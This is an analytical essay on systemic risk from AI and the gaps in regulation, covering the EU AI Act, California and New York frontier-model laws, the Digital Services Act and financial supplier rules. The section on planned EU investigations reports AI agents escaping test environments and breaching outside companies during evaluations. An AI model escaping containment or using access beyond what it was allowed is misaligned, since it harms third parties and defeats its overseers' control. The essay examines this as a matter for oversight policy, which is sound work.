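| Shared failure | A death after a faulty update to a triage model | Careers lost to repeated discrimination |
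| Spread between agents | Theft or publication of private data | Mistakes copied into so many records that nobody can find them all |
| Simultaneous reaction | Rare, since most losses are financial | The failure of a bank during a run |
| Strategic behaviour between agents with different owners | Rare, since most losses are financial | The collapse of a fishery |
| Mass reliance by users | A death after someone follows bad medical advice | An election result after weeks of persuasion |
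| Overload or displacement of institutions | The deportation of a refugee who is then killed | The loss of staff who could take decisions back from AI |

The theorem applies directly only to the middle column, where data theft is the clearest example. A deportation is different because officials usually have time to review the decision before carrying it out.

Monitoring can still prevent the harms in the right-hand column, because there is time to see them coming and act. Fishing companies can measure the stock each season and reduce their catch while enough fish remain. They are more likely to do so if they agree in advance how low the stock may fall before everyone has to stop.

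## What current regulation covers and misses

Many of the controls described so far need someone with the legal power to impose them. Existing laws give regulators this power over AI models, online platforms, suppliers and regulated firms such as banks, but rarely over the connections between them. For example, the EU can order a developer to correct a faulty model, but it has no list of the hospitals that depend on that model.

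| Law | What it covers | Who enforces it | Heaviest sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | The most capable general-purpose models | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
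| New York's RAISE Act | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | European Commission | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Technology suppliers critical to finance | EU banking, insurance and markets authorities | Daily penalties for up to six months |
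| UK critical third parties regime | Suppliers to finance that the Treasury designates | Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority | Ban on supplying financial firms |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply only to those with "systemic risk". Hacker and colleagues find three conditions in the definition, which is in Article 3(65):

- The risk is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
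- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.
- It can spread at scale through the products that others build on the models.

These conditions are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which are single calculations such as additions. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about

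6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

and falls just below the line. With 20 trillion tokens it would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ and fall above it. A developer can argue that a model above the line poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it.

Developers of designated models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, secure them against attack and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how, and developers who follow it are presumed to comply. It lists four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers must also consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that this duty will have much effect. For example, a developer might never check whether its model would make forty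 lenders refuse seasonal workers.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, examine models, order changes and restrict sales. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises an implementing regulation that sets out how developers must give access to a model and how they can respond to preliminary findings. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. These companies could be a useful source of warnings, because several of them might report the same fault before the model's developer notices it.

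The office is small for this work. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first major test of these powers concerns AI agents that attacked outsiders during safety and security evaluations. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that Claude models had hacked into three companies. Both developers had briefed the Commission by the end of July, according to Foo (2026). *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar case in September.

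OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms that the Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since.

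Formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies, and it has not found that either broke the law.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies to a model that escapes during testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the lawyer Barry Scannell told Euronews the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes its test and affects the EU market. The Hugging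 Face breach affected customers in the EU, so the Act could apply to it under the official's interpretation.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this may not help the Commission. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and neither company intended its agents to attack others.

The Commission might instead rely on how developers use models internally. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety, argues that the Act may apply once a company deploys a system internally. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) likewise warns that the Act may cover models never released to the public. On this view, an agent that does a developer's everyday research could fall under the Act, while an agent undergoing a test would not. The two uses may be hard to distinguish, because a developer can test an agent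 by giving it real work.

The exemption lets developers experiment freely because nobody outside can be hurt, but that reason no longer applies when an agent reaches another company's computers. This is a good argument for amending the text but a weaker basis for a fine, which requires a breach of the text as it stands.

It is also unclear which incidents developers must report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach but that similar incidents in future may not have to be reported. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on a later incident, known as RubyGems, and that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. If developers report only the worst cases, the AI Office will miss the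 small failures that could warn of a larger one.

### Does the Act regulate the wrong models?

Hacker and colleagues argue that the Act is conceptually wrong to tie systemic risk to the most advanced models. In finance, systemic risk concerns how institutions affect one another, and a network of ordinary banks can collapse. Ordinary AI models can also cause widespread harm, since agents don't need to be the most capable available to keep petrol prices high or drain a bank's deposits.

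Which risks count as systemic depends partly on what it means for a risk to be "specific" to advanced capabilities. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broad reading but think a narrower one prevails, under which a risk counts only if the most advanced models make it significantly worse. Suppose discrimination by ordinary models costs society 100 a year, and discrimination by advanced models would cost 105. Suppose also that ordinary models add 1 to the expected cost of cyberattacks, and advanced models add 20. Under the narrower reading, only the cyber risk would count as systemic, although discrimination costs five times as much.

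The definition also creates what Hacker and colleagues call a "moving target problem". A model that millions of people rely on can lose its systemic-risk status when better models appear, even if nobody has stopped using it. The definition requires an impact on the EU market too, and damage to courts or elections is hard to express in market terms. Hacker and colleagues therefore recommend reading "market" broadly enough to include the fundamental rights that EU law protects within it.

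Compute thresholds still have practical advantages. A developer can count operations before releasing a model, when nobody yet knows how many people will use it. A clear number leaves less room for argument than a judgement about society as a whole. A threshold also spares small companies an expensive assessment and lets a regulator with few staff concentrate on the most likely sources of severe harm.

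Hacker and colleagues accept these as reasons for choosing whom to regulate, but want the law to keep that choice separate from the definition of systemic risk. This seems right, because a regulator with 40 safety staff can't examine every model, and leaving one out does not make it safe. A threshold based on use would fill part of the gap. It might cover a model once hospitals or lenders that serve a certain share of the population depend on it, however much computation its training took.

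### California, New York and the 10²⁶ line

California's law has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a safety framework, describe their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. New York's similar law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours.

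These laws mainly cover catastrophes. California's definition requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Thousands of wrongful loan refusals would not qualify, nor would collusion that adds a few cents to every litre of petrol. Incidents must also be severe, and most of those the law lists involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. In *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, Whitford (2026) therefore sees a gap for serious failures during testing that do not threaten imminent catastrophe.

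Enforcement of California's law has barely been tested. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this. The law's $1 million fine is small for the largest developers, since a company with annual revenue of $30 billion earns that much in about 18 minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would cost the same company $900 million, or 11 days' revenue.

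A fixed threshold can also become outdated. Hacker and colleagues note that more efficient use of compute and advances in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) have already cast doubt on the EU's threshold. The same trend could leave capable models outside the scope of the state laws.

If developers need only a third as much computation each year to reach the same capability, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations now will take 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after, close to the EU's lower threshold. It would then fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, so the law would not require a safety report for it. Its developer would still be covered if it had trained, or begun to train, another model above the threshold. The EU can designate individual models below its threshold. California cannot, although a state department must advise the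 legislature each year on whether to update the definitions. Compute still makes sense as a first filter but works badly as the only one.

Britain has no equivalent law. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the government's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers.

### Platforms under the Digital Services Act

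The Digital Services Act depends on the number of users instead of technical capability. Under Article 33, the Commission designates platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks every year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The law has no single definition of systemic risk but lists four groups:

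- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- gender-based violence and harm to public health, children and people's wellbeing

Article 35 requires companies to reduce the risks they find, for example by changing how they recommend content. Independent auditors check their work every year, and approved researchers can request internal data, which could help reveal hidden persuasion.

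Hacker and colleagues think this law identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, because a platform's duties do not end when a more advanced rival appears. It also covers risks that spread among users, while the AI Act covers risks that spread from a model into the products built on it.

The Commission has used the law against AI built into a platform. In January 2026 it began investigating whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of Grok before adding it to the service. A month earlier it had fined X €120 million for other breaches, including misleading blue check marks and poor access to data for researchers.

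Standalone chatbots fit the law less well because it covers platforms and search engines. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the law's threshold. But someone who asks a chatbot for advice on a quarrel is not obviously using a search engine, and flattery carries the same risks whether or not the exchange counts as search.

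When a platform includes an AI model, the AI Act generally presumes that a risk assessment under the Digital Services Act is enough, unless significant new risks emerge. Hacker and colleagues accept this only if the platform assesses the model and platform together. A company that adds AI summaries to its search engine, for instance, would have to check how often the model is wrong, how many people see each error and whether they still read the original sources. Separate reviews of the model and the search engine could both miss the combined effect.

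### Suppliers and firms in finance

Financial regulators come closest to directly supervising institutions' dependence on the same suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025. Its criteria for a critical supplier include how a large failure would affect financial stability, how many important institutions rely on the supplier, and how easily they could replace it. The first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, names 19 companies, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. It includes no company whose main business is developing AI models.

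EU authorities can inspect these suppliers and recommend changes. A supplier that obstructs them faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily turnover for up to six months, which adds up to at most about 0.5% of its annual turnover. EU authorities cannot directly force a supplier to follow a recommendation, but national authorities can, as a last resort, require banks to suspend or end their use of its service. This is hard to do with a supplier that everyone uses, because its rivals may lack the capacity to take on all its customers at once.

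In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. Without a designation, regulators have to act mainly through a supplier's customers. The power cut at Google's London data centre in October 2026 showed how much can depend on one supplier.

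Financial firms remain responsible for what they outsource. When the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many lost access to their accounts. Regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million, and fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to ensure that TSB supervised its supplier properly. Financial firms that use AI suppliers could face similar penalties, although the TSB case did not involve AI.

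Reed and colleagues argue that this approach works less well for agents. Financial regulation assumes that managers can foresee risks and control them. But a bank may not know about a model's weakness because the supplier kept it confidential or did not know either, or because the weakness appears only when several companies' products interact. Supervision after the event also comes too late if an agent has already moved the money. A review for the Financial Conduct Authority warned that regulators may struggle to identify who is responsible for decisions made through AI.

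The AI Act will impose new duties, including human oversight, on lenders that use AI to judge creditworthiness. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties until December 2027. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the amendment is now in force. The Financial Stability Board published a report on AI practices in June 2026, but the board cannot impose rules on firms, so any effect depends on national regulators.

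### Coverage of the six mechanisms

| Mechanism | Rule that applies | Power available | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared failure | Supplier oversight in finance; AI Act for the most capable models | Inspect suppliers, order a developer to correct a model | Outside finance, little oversight of how many services share a model; no answer to separate models that make the same mistake |
| Spread between agents | AI Act duties on security and incidents | Order a developer to reduce the risk | No regulator controls the messages between different companies' agents |
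| Simultaneous reaction | Rules for exchanges and banks | Halt trading, lend to banks | No halt across separate banks, shops and consumer agents |
| Strategic behaviour between agents with different owners | Competition law | Fine companies, order them to change software | Usually no breach without an agreement |
| Mass reliance by users | Digital Services Act; AI Act on harmful manipulation | Demand data, audits and changes | Uncertain cover for chatbots; neither law lists the loss of varied opinions as a risk |
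| Overload or displacement of institutions | Administrative law; AI Act rules for high-risk uses from December 2027 | Overturn decisions, require human oversight | No general duty to keep enough staff to work without AI |

Most current regulatory powers apply to one company at a time. They are enough when one company causes the problem, as with a developer's faulty update, but not when every company complies and the harm comes from their combined behaviour. For example, a regulator could inspect each of ten banks and approve its AI agents, yet have no power to test what happens when all ten banks' agents react to the same rumour.

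### The case for and against system-wide powers

Supporters of new laws want regulators to be able to examine combinations of AI systems. Hacker and colleagues call for broader risk assessments that include interaction between agents, and for closer coordination between the bodies that enforce the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Soares that recent incidents had shown current safeguards to be "entirely inadequate". Others want clearer liability rules. The Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have partly harmonised these rules across the EU, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law.

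The EU considers its existing rules sufficient. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new regulation, although experts doubt that US law covers agents that act against their developers' wishes. Lawsuits are especially weak against system-wide harm, because victims must show that the harm would not have happened without a particular defendant's conduct.

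Hacker and colleagues collect objections to broad duties from earlier research. Critics argue that vague duties leave a lot to political discretion. They also argue that computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists can reasonably model the same risk in incompatible ways, and that the law gives no principled way to choose between the results. A company might therefore spend heavily on an assessment and still not know whether it had complied.

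Overlapping laws can also require several assessments of the same product. A search company that develops an advanced model and sells it to banks could have to deal with the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and financial supervisors. The cost may discourage new products, particularly from smaller companies. The paperwork may also make risks look controlled without making anyone safer.

These objections are strongest against a general duty to prevent systemic risk and much weaker against a duty to report simple facts. Suppose eight companies each sell software to five of the forty lenders, so that none looks critical to the market. If the lenders also had to name the underlying model, a regulator could see at once that all forty depended on the same one.

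EU financial firms already keep a register of their technology contracts, which also lists important subcontractors for critical services. Adding the name and version of each AI model would cost little compared with a new risk assessment. Similar registers could cover hospitals and public agencies. If a register showed heavy dependence, the next step would be joint tests.

Compulsory limits on how many hospitals can share a model need more caution, because they could force some hospitals to use a worse one every day. A rule requiring a tested fallback would often be better. The register of models in use would need strong protection, because an attacker could use it to choose which model to target.
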